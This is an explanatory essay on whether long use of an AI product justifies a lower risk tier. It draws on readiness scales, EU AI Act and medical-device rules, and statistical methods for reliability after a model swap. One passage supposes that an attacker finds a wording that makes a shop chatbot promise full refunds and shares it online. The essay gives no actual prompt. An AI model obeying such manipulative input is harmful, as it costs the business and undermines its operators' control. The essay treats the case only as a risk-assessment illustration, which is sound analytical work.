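# Is Technological Maturity a Sound Proxy for Low Risk in AI Deployment?

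## What technological maturity means and where it counts as a sign of low risk

Technological maturity measures how long and how widely people have used a technology for a given purpose, and how much they know about the ways it fails. Regulators, standards committees and company review boards often treat it as a sign of low risk, so a method with twenty years of use tends to get a shorter review than a new one. This makes some sense, because long use gives people time to notice what goes wrong.

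Treating maturity as a sign of low risk is awkward for artificial intelligence. An AI product can keep its name, screen and purpose for years while a supplier replaces the trained model that produces its answers. The product may still be called mature, but how much of the earlier experience with it still applies depends partly on what "mature" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

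### A chatbot and its parts

Suppose an online furniture shop opened a chatbot in 2023 to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop's programmers wrote the web page and the chatbot's standing instructions, but they did not train the model that produces the answers. The shop rents that model, called the chatbot's *underlying model*, from an AI company.

AI companies release such models in successive versions. A *snapshot* is a fixed version with its own identifier, often a date. An *alias* is a model name that stays the same while the company can change the snapshot it refers to. If the shop's software uses a snapshot, it gets the same model until the supplier withdraws it. If the software uses an alias, it can start getting answers from a different model even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

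*Risk* here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which also underlies the main risk standards for machinery and medical devices. Both probability and severity matter for the chatbot. It might fairly often give a customer the wrong last day for a refund, costing the customer forty euros. Very rarely, it might give wrong instructions for fixing a tall bookcase to a wall, and the bookcase could fall on a child.

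*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the grid the US military uses to combine likelihood and severity. The rows run from "frequent" to "eliminated" and the columns from "catastrophic" to "negligible". A frequent fault with negligible consequences rates as medium, and so does an improbable catastrophe. A clean record supports moving an entry to a less probable row but not to a milder column, because severity depends on what people use the technology for. On this grid, a possible catastrophe never drops below medium unless somebody eliminates the hazard.

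A *risk tier* is a category of expected harm with checks and safeguards set in advance. The shop's review board might have a low tier, in which an employee reads a sample of conversations each month, and a high tier, in which an employee approves every answer before the customer sees it. To choose between them, the board needs to estimate the risk. It can't measure risk directly, so it relies on a *proxy*, something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to measure. Its proxy for low risk is that the chatbot has run for three years with few complaints.

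### Four things that people call maturity

The board could have meant any of four things. The first is the age of the technology, or how long people have used this kind of method. The second is its technology readiness level, a formal grade for how far a technology has come from an idea towards proven operation. The third is the product's own record. The fourth is that the product works in a field, such as banking, medicine or customer service, where people have relied on computers for decades. A review form with a single box marked "established technology" lets any of these count, although they often lead to different answers. Three invented cases show how much those answers can differ.

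| System | Age of the technology | Readiness level | Record of this product | History of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot, a week after the supplier moved the alias to a new snapshot | Short: such chatbots came into wide use only from late 2022 | 9, if nobody reopens the old assessment | Three years, nearly all of them with other models | Long |
| A bank's new credit scorecard, which uses logistic regression, a simple statistical formula | Many decades | About 7: on trial in one branch | None | Long |
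| A ten-year-old spam filter that a hospital begins to use for sorting patients' messages by urgency | Long | 9 for spam, far lower for urgency | Ten years, all of them on spam | Long in medicine, none for this task |

Nearly every entry in the last column is the same, which is a reason to distrust it. Banks have auditors, complaints departments and supervisors, and they know from long experience how lending goes wrong, so they may catch a bad decision that a younger industry would miss. But this knowledge is about banking, and the board can learn very little from it about how a particular model will answer a particular question.

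A product's track record comes closest to evidence about the product itself, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many uses the record covers and whether the technology and the task have stayed the same. The chatbot's record fails the second condition because the supplier changed the underlying technology, even though the task stayed the same. The spam filter's record fails it because the hospital used the same technology for a different task.

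### The case for trusting mature technology

Steimers and Schneider, of a German institute for occupational safety, wrote for people who must assess the risk of machines and protective devices that contain AI. They identify eight sources of risk, including security, hardware and the degree of automation. They define the eighth, technological maturity, as how mature and error-free a technology is in a particular application.

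The phrase "in a certain application context" limits that definition to a particular use, so the hospital cannot rely on the spam filter's ten years. "Error-free" is a bigger problem. If maturity includes freedom from errors, mature technology is safer by definition, and anyone using the definition still has to find out whether an old technology is mature in that sense, because its age alone doesn't show that.

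Their argument for maturity is that a new technology may carry risks that nobody yet knows of or can assess, while a mature one usually comes with more data from practice, so people can identify and assess its risks more easily. This seems right, and it is a substantial point in the proxy's favour. A board that knows how a product fails can choose a cheap safeguard aimed at that failure instead of trying to guard against every possible one. But this is only a reason to expect less uncertainty about a risk, and a well-understood risk can still be large. Carpenters have used circular saws for well over a century and understand the danger well, but the saws can still cut off fingers.

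Steimers and Schneider also mention the idea of a system *proven in use*, meaning one considered dependable because it has run for a long time without failing. They trace the idea to IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. They write that people usually trust such a system more because they assume someone has discovered and fixed its weaknesses. That assumption can be wrong if nobody was looking for them. A customer who loses a refund because of a wrong date may never learn that the date was wrong, and the shop will count the conversation as a success.

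As Steimers and Schneider explain, an engineer can trace how and why a conventional program reached a decision. This is much harder with a complex trained model. So an engineer who corrects a fault in ordinary code can usually say what else the correction affects, while a company that retrains a model to correct a fault has less basis for saying that everything else works as before.

To determine maturity, the two recommend either the market's experience with a technology or a systematic analysis of how the system behaves in operation. For the analysis one needs the hours of operation in a similar application and the incidents that users reported during those hours. This is a sensible measure. The scale that follows it is a different sort of thing. It has six classes:

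- *current*: the technology is in use and has support;
- *preferred*: it is already the usual choice for most applications;
- *limited*: it is operational for a limited number of applications;
- *strategic*: it will probably become operational only in the medium or long term;
- *emerging*: researchers are still testing it for possible future use;
- *out of service*: it is about to fall out of use.

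None of the six refers to failures. They describe adoption and support, and by that standard the language models behind chatbots became "current" within a few years simply because so many companies bought them. A class based on popularity is easy to observe, as a proxy should be, but it is only loosely connected with harm. The paper is stricter about hardware. It ranks components with quantified reliability first, at four levels of safety integrity, followed by components that have only a good field record, and then recent releases.

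The two authors' caveat matters more than the classes: awareness of risk can decrease over time with mature technologies, so the benefits of maturity depend on continuous monitoring and adequate maintenance. If a review board moves a product to a lower tier because it is mature, and that tier comes with less monitoring, the board removes a condition the benefits depend on. It could avoid this by relaxing other duties and leaving the monitoring alone, but only if it remembers why the monitoring was there.

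Steimers and Schneider built their taxonomy of risk sources from the research literature and checked it against existing rules and a number of fatal accidents. They did not measure whether mature AI systems fail less often than new ones. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance standard on managing AI risk, also lists technology readiness as a source of risk. This adds only modest support, because Steimers and Schneider had compared their list with work in progress at the committee that produced the standard. Both sources show that specialists think an assessor should consider maturity, but neither establishes how far a good maturity grade should lower the risk tier.

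### Readiness levels and their AI versions

The best-known formal measure of technological maturity is the *technology readiness level* (TRL). Hobbs and colleagues recount that NASA began the scale in the 1970s and formalised its current nine levels in the 1990s. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 9, the finished system has worked in an actual mission, with documented results. The US Air Force and the European Space Agency adopted the scale, and it has since spread well beyond space technology. Some researchers complain that this spread has diluted its meaning.

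The scale usefully measures whether anyone has made the technology work outside the laboratory, but it does not measure how severe a failure would be. It also assumes that the design stays the same. Hobbs and colleagues note that NASA engineers qualify a design once, however many copies they then build, as long as the design does not change. That condition is reasonable for a valve or an antenna, which an engineer can check against the drawings, but the furniture shop cannot check whether its model has changed if its software calls the model by an alias.

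Autonomous systems pose further problems, according to the same source, because their capabilities consist of decisions, which are harder to track than weight or power consumption, and because they must behave properly across a wide and poorly defined range of circumstances. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make a similar case about military AI, arguing that a model can reach TRL 7 (a prototype working in its operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add that a system that was ready when it entered service can become unready later if its performance drifts or someone retrains it.

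Several groups have responded with readiness scales made for AI. Of these, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) deals most directly with change. Its scale runs from level 0 to level 9, and two of its rules apply to the chatbot. A system is only as mature as its least mature part, and if a team changes any component of a system already in service, the changed version must go back to level 7 or earlier.

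At level 7, engineers connect a model to the rest of a production system. They test critical scenarios and run each model, and each successor, on a fixed "golden dataset" to see whether the new one does worse. At level 8, the team can run the model in shadow mode, where it processes live data for a while so that engineers can see how susceptible it is to a loss of performance. Under these rules, the chatbot would fall from level 9 to level 7 no later than the day its model changed, and it would have to be tested despite three years of good service. Lavin and colleagues offer this as good engineering practice drawn from their own work on spacecraft and machine learning, and the furniture shop has no obligation to follow it.

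Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merge this scale with two others into what they call the Unified AI Readiness Level. A grader begins with the most realistic setting in which the system has demonstrably worked, which gives a provisional level ℓ from 1 to 9. Six further checks then cap it. They concern the specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, the necessary expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. Each cap c is 9 if there is no stated problem, and 6 or 4 if there is one, depending on how bad it is. A last term ρ is 7 for a system in a regulated field without certification and 9 otherwise. The level is the smallest of these numbers:

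level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

Suppose the chatbot has three years of monitored operation, so ℓ is 9, but according to its documents, nobody has settled whether the shop may lawfully use the customers' conversations. The cap for legality is 4, so the chatbot is at level 4. Because the formula takes a minimum and not an average, a long record cannot make up for a defect elsewhere.

Under the scale, a product also does not inherit the maturity of its components. A shop that builds a new chatbot on a widely used model starts without the model's grade. If a developer reworks part of a system already in service, the grader classifies the system by the current state of that part. Graders also judge a system on the full range of uses its makers claim for it, so a chatbot's record on delivery dates does not show that it can handle questions about bookcases. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) extends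 this kind of grading to the standing instructions that a company writes for its model, using nine levels modeled on NASA's.

Vasquez and colleagues also report an earlier result that commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, can score as low as level 1 on an AI readiness scale. This result comes from *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), which applied the scale to hypothetical systems, so it does not prove that established AI products are unsafe. The scale was designed for national security and is also called AI Readiness Level, but it is separate from the unified scale of that name. It requires a system to meet minimum standards on five criteria: alignment with its operators' intentions, justified confidence from testing, governance, the readiness of its data and the readiness of its human users.

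The result therefore shows only that the two scales measure different things, and that a system can meet the definition of TRL 9 and still fail badly on the newer criteria. It does not show how many real products at TRL 9 do so. Browne and Bailey's later paper explains the reasoning behind the same five criteria at more length but scores no systems, so it does not provide that number either.

An AI system's readiness grade can depend on the scale used. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade ten graduate theses on several scales. The average was 4.7 on NASA's original scale, 6.2 on an adaptation for AI that researchers at the European Commission had proposed, and 4.5 on the unified scale, where a panel of separate model-based graders did the grading. A thesis on detecting tomatoes scored 4, 7 and 4 respectively. A board that asks for "the readiness level" of an AI system may therefore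 get an answer three levels higher or lower depending on the scale. The exercise cannot show which scale is right, because the sample was small and came from one institution, and there were no grades from human experts to compare with.

### Where rules reward maturity

European law gives maturity a formal role in at least two places, with quite different benefits and different rules about what has to be old.

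The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe systems that the Commission thinks fall outside that definition. One group improves or speeds up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Commission says these systems can draw inferences in a narrow way but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of consolidated use could be one indication of this.

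If a system in long use does fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, none of the duties that the Act attaches to AI systems apply to it. This often matters less in practice because, by the Commission's account, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act anyway. The Commission also writes only that long use "could be" an indication that a system falls outside the definition. Its guidelines are not binding, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission asks readers to judge each system on its specific characteristics.

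Years of use serve here as a sign of simplicity. The Commission's examples are a learned shortcut inside a physics-based weather simulation and a program that divides up bandwidth on a satellite. It also excludes some very simple prediction tools, such as one that uses past data to estimate how long customer support will take to resolve a request. The furniture shop might well have such an estimator on the same page as its chatbot. The estimator falls outside the Act's definition because it only calculates an average. The chatbot uses a trained model to generate text, which the Commission treats as a typical output of AI, and it would remain within the definition however long it had been in service.

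So the guidelines do much less for old products in general than the phrase about many years might suggest. Even for the narrow group, a doubt remains, because a method's simplicity and age are poor guides to how severe a mistake would be. The severity depends on the decision someone bases on the output. For example, very old mathematics can produce both a wrong bandwidth forecast and a wrong mortgage refusal.

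The guidelines contain no rule for a system that qualifies and then receives a new component, so the answer has to come from the definition. If the owner of an optimisation tool replaces its regression formula with a large neural network that makes its own decisions, the tool's characteristics change, and under the Commission's approach it must be assessed again. The guidelines do not require anyone to report such a change, so the new assessment depends on the owner noticing that it is due.

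Medical device regulation is the other area where maturity counts as a sign of low risk. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), manufacturers of implants and other high-risk devices must normally run clinical investigations (studies on patients). They must also submit technical documents to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The MDR lightens these duties for certain "well-established technologies". *European Commission expands list of well-established technologies under MDR* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes two new legal acts that lengthen the lists of such devices. According to *New EU rules make it easier to keep trusted medical devices* (Russo, 2026), with effect from 24 July 2026, the list of device types exempt from new clinical investigations grew from 12 to 67, and the list of implants with a simpler document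 review grew from 12 to 35.

The lists include sutures, staples, dental fillings, crowns, screws, plates and similar objects. Makers of these devices must still carry out and document a clinical evaluation, for which they can use existing data, and must keep monitoring the devices after sale. Because the technology is mature, they don't have to produce new evidence on a question that existing evidence already answers.

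There is a good argument for treating maturity as a sign of low risk, and it concerns patients as much as money. Russo, who writes for the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, explains that companies could hardly justify a costly clinical study of a device that everyone already trusted. As a result, some familiar devices reached hospitals late, and some hospitals had fewer to choose from. An industry body has an interest in saying so, but Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the EU's device rules also found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. Regulators who ignore maturity also have less time for other devices because they must review familiar ones such as sutures.

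In December 2025, the European Commission proposed going further in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025). According to the dentists' organisation CED (2026), a general definition of a "well-established technology device" would replace the lists in three articles of the MDR, although the Commission could still publish lists. Under the definition, a device must belong to a generic group with a single, common and stable design. The group must have well-known clinical performance, a long history on the EU market and no past association with safety issues. Its devices must be standard care, with little change in what doctors use them for.

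A long history is only one of several conditions, so the drafters evidently did not think it sufficient. The history also has to belong to the group of products as a whole. A company that starts making sutures tomorrow has no record of its own, but its sutures could qualify because of other companies' records. This is reasonable for sutures, since the new company's product is nearly identical to existing ones. But the rule would work poorly for chatbots, because two that look identical to the customer can run on entirely different models.

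The proposed criteria have drawn objections from both sides. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that words such as "simple", "stable" and "long history" leave room for interpretation, and the law firm would have liked the relaxation to go further. According to a lawyer quoted by Eglovitch, notified bodies fear that the definition may be too broad and may bring lighter treatment to devices that do not deserve it. Notified bodies earn fees from the reviews in question, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

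One of the proposed benefits is hard to reconcile with Steimers and Schneider's caveat that attention to familiar risks can fade with time. Manufacturers of high-risk devices write periodic safety update reports, which review what has happened with a device since it went on sale. Baker McKenzie notes that the proposal would end the notified body's review of these reports for well-established implants in the two highest risk classes. The manufacturer would still monitor the device, but an outsider would no longer check its findings. If attention does fade, this is an odd requirement to relax. Skipping a new clinical study of a bone screw is much easier to defend, because the screw hasn't changed and the old studies still apply.

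Whether a device keeps its exemption after a design change depends on whether the present law or the proposed definition applies. The present exemptions cover named types of device. A listed screw with an altered thread is still a screw, so going by the name alone it would stay exempt, though its manufacturer must continue the clinical evaluation. The proposed definition would give a reviewer more grounds to question the exemption, since a device that departs far from the common design presumably no longer belongs to the group with the good record. The word "stable" doesn't settle how large a variation counts as a departure, though with a screw a reviewer can at least measure how the new design differs from the old.

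## What a long record of safe use can prove about a changed system

After a *model swap*, which replaces a product's underlying model with another, the furniture shop cannot measure the difference the way a reviewer could compare two bone screws. It has three years of experience with other models, and it can run some tests on the new one. Engineers who assess safety software for nuclear plants and railways have long faced the same problem, and they have worked out fairly exactly how much evidence an old record provides about a changed system. It provides some, though probably less than most review boards would guess.

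### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot has held a million conversations and has never told a customer to do something dangerous. The probability p that it will do so in the next conversation may still be above zero, because a system can go a long time without a rare failure by luck. The chance of one safe conversation is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, the chance of n safe conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

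A statistician then looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. For the chatbot, that bound is 3 in a million. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the same calculation for a side effect that never appeared in a trial, since its absence from the trial doesn't show that the drug can't cause it.

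Showing that a system has a very low failure rate takes a very long record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give figures for software that runs continuously. To be 95% confident of less than one failure per 100,000 hours, an assessor needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which is about 34 years on a single machine. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as long. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, cite the result that if all we know about a system is that it has run for x hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running another x hours without failing.

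The arithmetic also holds only if the system stayed the same for all n uses, people go on using it under the same conditions, and somebody noticed every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. However long the record, use in places with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

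The chatbot's record is probably weakest on whether anyone noticed its failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, advises researchers who find zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the shop hears about only one dangerous answer in a hundred, a million conversations without a complaint limit the rate of reported failures to 3 in a million, but the actual rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

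### Proven in use

IEC 61508 applies these conditions literally. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard allows an assessor to count a system as proven in use only on evidence from an identical system under identical conditions. By that rule, the shop's million conversations no longer count as evidence once the supplier moves the alias to a new snapshot.

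Salako and his co-authors think one could reasonably object that discarding the old evidence after even a small change is "too Draconian". They accept that this evidence is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict, but they still consider it relevant, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, though they can. Discarding the old evidence does the most harm where the required reliability is so high that direct evidence is always insufficient.

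*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating safety software, argues against relaxing the conditions in the guidance on "proven in use", even though it admits that they make the guidance all but inapplicable to most software. Software contains many sharp decision points, so a slight difference in input can produce a completely different result.

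The chapter's objection would defeat any attempt by the shop to repair the rule of three by counting, say, half of the old conversations, because the mathematics gives no basis for choosing that fraction. But an assessor can still use the old record by making a separate claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, point out that people already reason this way. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before, and under the US 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They found no mathematical account of how much an assessor can conclude from such a claim.

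Without it, the records of predecessors help only modestly. Littlewood and Wright modelled a family of similar products, where the assessor has no reason to think any one better than the others. In their model, three earlier products had each handled ten million demands (occasions on which the system has to act) without a failure. Under most of the starting assumptions they tried, the chance that a fourth product would do the same was about 0.75. If the fourth product had already done so, its chance of handling ten million more without a failure was above 0.9 under every assumption. That chance is better than the even chance mentioned earlier because their assumptions gave extra weight to extremely small failure probabilities. They conjecture that the chance of the kth product in a family matching its flawless predecessors tends to (k − 1)/k, which would be an even chance for a product with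 only one predecessor.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new system. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with these beliefs, and reports the worst result any of those priors gives.

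Littlewood and colleagues apply this to a system that replaces another. In their simplest case, the assessor needs two numbers: p, the old system's failure probability, and c, the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability is p or less.

Before any tests, the worst case is easy to find. With probability c, the new system is no worse than the old one, and the worst it can then be is exactly as bad. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs rules out that it fails every single time. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

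c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p at 3 in a million and c at 0.95, the bound is 5%. Almost all of that comes from the assessor's 5% doubt about the change, so the bound would still be 5% if the old chatbot had held a billion safe conversations instead of a million.

Of course, nobody seriously expects the new chatbot to fail every time, and a single successful test rules that out. After n tests without a failure, the worst case is a version bad enough to matter but good enough to have slipped through. Call its failure probability x. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by its chance of passing all n tests, so the bound on the expected failure probability, B, becomes

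B = [c p (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) x (1 − x)ⁿ] / [c (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − x)ⁿ]

where x takes whichever value above p makes B largest. That value turns out to be (1 + nB)/(n + 1), usually a little more than 1/n. After 1,000 clean tests, then, the version to worry about is one that fails about once in 1,000 conversations. It would have a 36% chance of passing all the tests.

### The chatbot's numbers

With c = 0.95 and p = 3 in a million, 1,000 clean tests lower the bound from 5% to about 22 in a million. After 6,500 tests, it is 5.9 in a million, about twice p. The table applies the same formula to other levels of confidence, with the same p.

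| Confidence that the new model is no worse (c) | Bound before testing | Bound after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 6 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 6.7 in a million | about 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 22 in a million | about 6,300 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 42 in a million | about 13,100 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 281 in a million | about 93,000 |

The old record has some value here. An assessor who ignored it and started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would, after 6,500 clean tests, expect about 1.5 failures in 10,000 conversations, about 26 times the bound for c = 0.95. But the shop gets this benefit only if it runs the tests. If a person needs two minutes to check each answer, 6,500 tests take about 27 working days, and the shop has to start again the next time it swaps the model.

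A longer history is a poor substitute for this work. If the old chatbot had held ten million safe conversations instead of one million, p would be ten times smaller, but the bound after 1,000 tests would fall only from 22 to 19 in a million. At this stage, nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the change, which more experience with the old model doesn't reduce.

The example also slightly overstates what the record shows, because it treats p as known when the rule of three gave only a 95% upper bound. Littlewood and colleagues account for doubt about the old system by subtracting it from c. If the shop takes the 95% bound to mean a 5% doubt (a loose reading of a confidence level), c falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the shop needs about 13,100 clean tests instead of 6,300.

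B also never falls below p, however many tests the new version passes, because the assessor has claimed only that the new version is no worse than the old. To justify a lower B, an assessor needs grounds for believing that the old system may have been much better than p, or even free of faults. That belief can be reasonable for a simple circuit that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend it for a language model.

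### Where the confidence comes from

Everything in the table depends heavily on c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified it, but they suggest some starting points. Bug fixes improve a program more often than they make it worse, so 0.5 is a cautious value for a repair. Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher value. Replacing a component with a better one may justify a lower value than it seems to, because a component that is better by its own specification can still make the whole system less reliable if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. A new model that beats the old one on its supplier's benchmarks could easily be worse at giving a shop correct refund dates.

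Salako and colleagues add that evidence for a better way of building systems is about systems in general, so a particular new system may still be worse than the one it replaces. The new system may be an unusually poor product of the better process, or the old one an unusually good product of the worse process. They would base confidence in a change on how often similar changes have done harm in the past. Few organizations have enough history for this. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 model swaps, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty does harm.

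Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to use everything known about the old system's reliability as the prior for the new one and then update it with the new tests, even when the assessor feels sure that the new version is better. The method looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000 but is uncertain, and the new system is definitely no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the method gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million.

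If the old system was terrible, the new one could be better and still be mediocre. Tests soon expose a terrible system, but a mediocre one can pass many tests. This kind of improvement therefore makes the new system's faults harder for tests to catch, so a clean result proves less than the shortcut implies.

A very good safety record in old conditions can even make it harder to show that a system is safe in new ones. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves from one city to another where conditions are probably no harder. At first, more miles without a fatality in the old city reduce the number needed in the new one. Past a certain point, the number needed rises again, eventually without limit. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that the car could be extremely safe in the old city and much less safe in the new one, and each additional fatality-free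 mile in the old city makes that combination more credible. An assessor who finds this absurd has to explain, with evidence, why the combination is unlikely.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to a closely related problem, which is finding the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly after a given number of successes and failures. In one example, the assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. With a standard prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges, in agreement with that prior, the worst case requires about 46,900. This is roughly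 ten times as many because the assessment leaves out beliefs that the assessor cannot defend.

They also discuss what to do when a test fails and a programmer fixes the fault. Citing earlier work, they explain that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. With one failure included, the requirement in the same example rises to about 52,300 demands. They accept that demonstrating extremely high reliability often remains infeasible. The method also requires assessors to turn varied evidence into probabilities.

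### Tests that resemble one another

All of these formulas treat n tests as n independent pieces of evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who is not quite certain that the tests are independent. In their model, one failure can make another more likely, so failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, the result of the first test determines all the others. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands then has a 0.9999 chance of passing every test, however many tests are run.

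In their example, the assessor has a 5% suspicion that the tests are linked in this way. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because, after enough clean results, the assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the tests would have come out clean even if the system were unsafe. The tests may be too easy, or whoever marks them may be missing the failures.

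In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that a record with a few isolated failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a spotless one, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also find that clean tests no longer reduce confidence if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults at all. They don't expect self-driving cars to meet this condition, since their software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same surely goes for chatbots.

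The shop could make this mistake by accident if an employee wrote 50 questions and had a program rephrase each of them 130 times. That would make 6,500 tests, but if the chatbot handles all the versions of a question alike, they count as only 50. The bound for c = 0.95 is then about 380 in a million instead of 5.9 in a million.

### Changed use and attackers

A record can also lose its value when the system stays the same but its use changes, as when the hospital gave the spam filter a new task. Littlewood and colleagues believe their results apply directly to this case, with c as the confidence that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

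Such confidence is hard to justify when the system may be attacked. The probability p is an average over what ordinary users do, while attackers look for the inputs that make the system fail. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, which a specific combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software routinely fails to do its main job. The operating record will usually contain no such episodes, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. A malicious insider who knows the combination could keep the software out of action almost all the time.

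Suppose a certain wording makes the chatbot promise a full refund on anything, and ordinary customers would use it once in a billion conversations. A record of a million conversations will almost certainly not include it. If somebody finds the wording and posts it online, hundreds of people may try it that afternoon. The probability of failure in those conversations will be close to 1, even though the chatbot has not changed and its record was accurate.

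A record of attacks that the chatbot has resisted would be better evidence, though it would quickly become outdated because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. The record would also have to come from the current model, since changing the model can introduce new vulnerabilities. Salako and Muhammad treat security as separate from reliability, and their results do not yet extend to security.

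### Severity

The value of p depends on what counts as a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood distinguish a failure from a dangerous failure. If a faulty sensor reports a spike in temperature and the emergency cooling doesn't start, the cooling system has failed, but nobody was in danger. The model that Salako and Zhao use does not distinguish between types of failure, which they list among its shortcomings.

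This matters for a model swap because a new model can fail less often than the old one and still cause more harm. Suppose the old model gave 200 wrong refund dates per million conversations and no dangerous advice, while the new one gives 100 wrong dates and five dangerous instructions about bookcases. The new model fails about half as often, so an assessor who was 95% confident that it would be no worse was right about the failure rate. But the risk has gone up, because a falling bookcase can kill a child.

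The shop therefore needs a separate p, a separate c and separate tests for each kind of harm, and its record contains much less evidence about each kind than its total size suggests. If one conversation in 10,000 is about fixing a tall bookcase to a wall, a million conversations include only 100 on that subject. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the answers about bookcases could be dangerous even though nobody has seen a dangerous one. Testing has an advantage over waiting here because the shop can choose its questions. A thousand varied and realistic questions about bookcases would provide as much evidence on this danger as ten million ordinary conversations.

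## Do older software and devices fail less? Data from large populations

Ordinary software faults mostly do become less frequent as software ages. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) summarises research, some of it using data from the 1960s, which found that users report the most bugs just after a release and fewer over time, because programmers fix the faults that people run into.

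The most detailed data concern *vulnerabilities*, the faults that an attacker can exploit. Open-source projects record every change to their code, so researchers can work out when a programmer introduced a vulnerability and how long it took someone to find it. These records are the strongest evidence that maturity is a sign of low risk, but they also show why the same software can become more dangerous as it gets older.

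### Old code in OpenBSD and Firefox

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They followed fifteen versions from May 1998 to November 2005 and collected 140 vulnerabilities. For each one, they searched earlier versions of the code by hand to find when it first appeared.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the first version Ozment and Schechter studied. People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the two halves (about 43 to 73, and 18 to 38) don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Rescorla's earlier study of other operating systems, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter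 attribute the disagreement partly to Rescorla's data, which did not reliably record when a vulnerability had entered the code.

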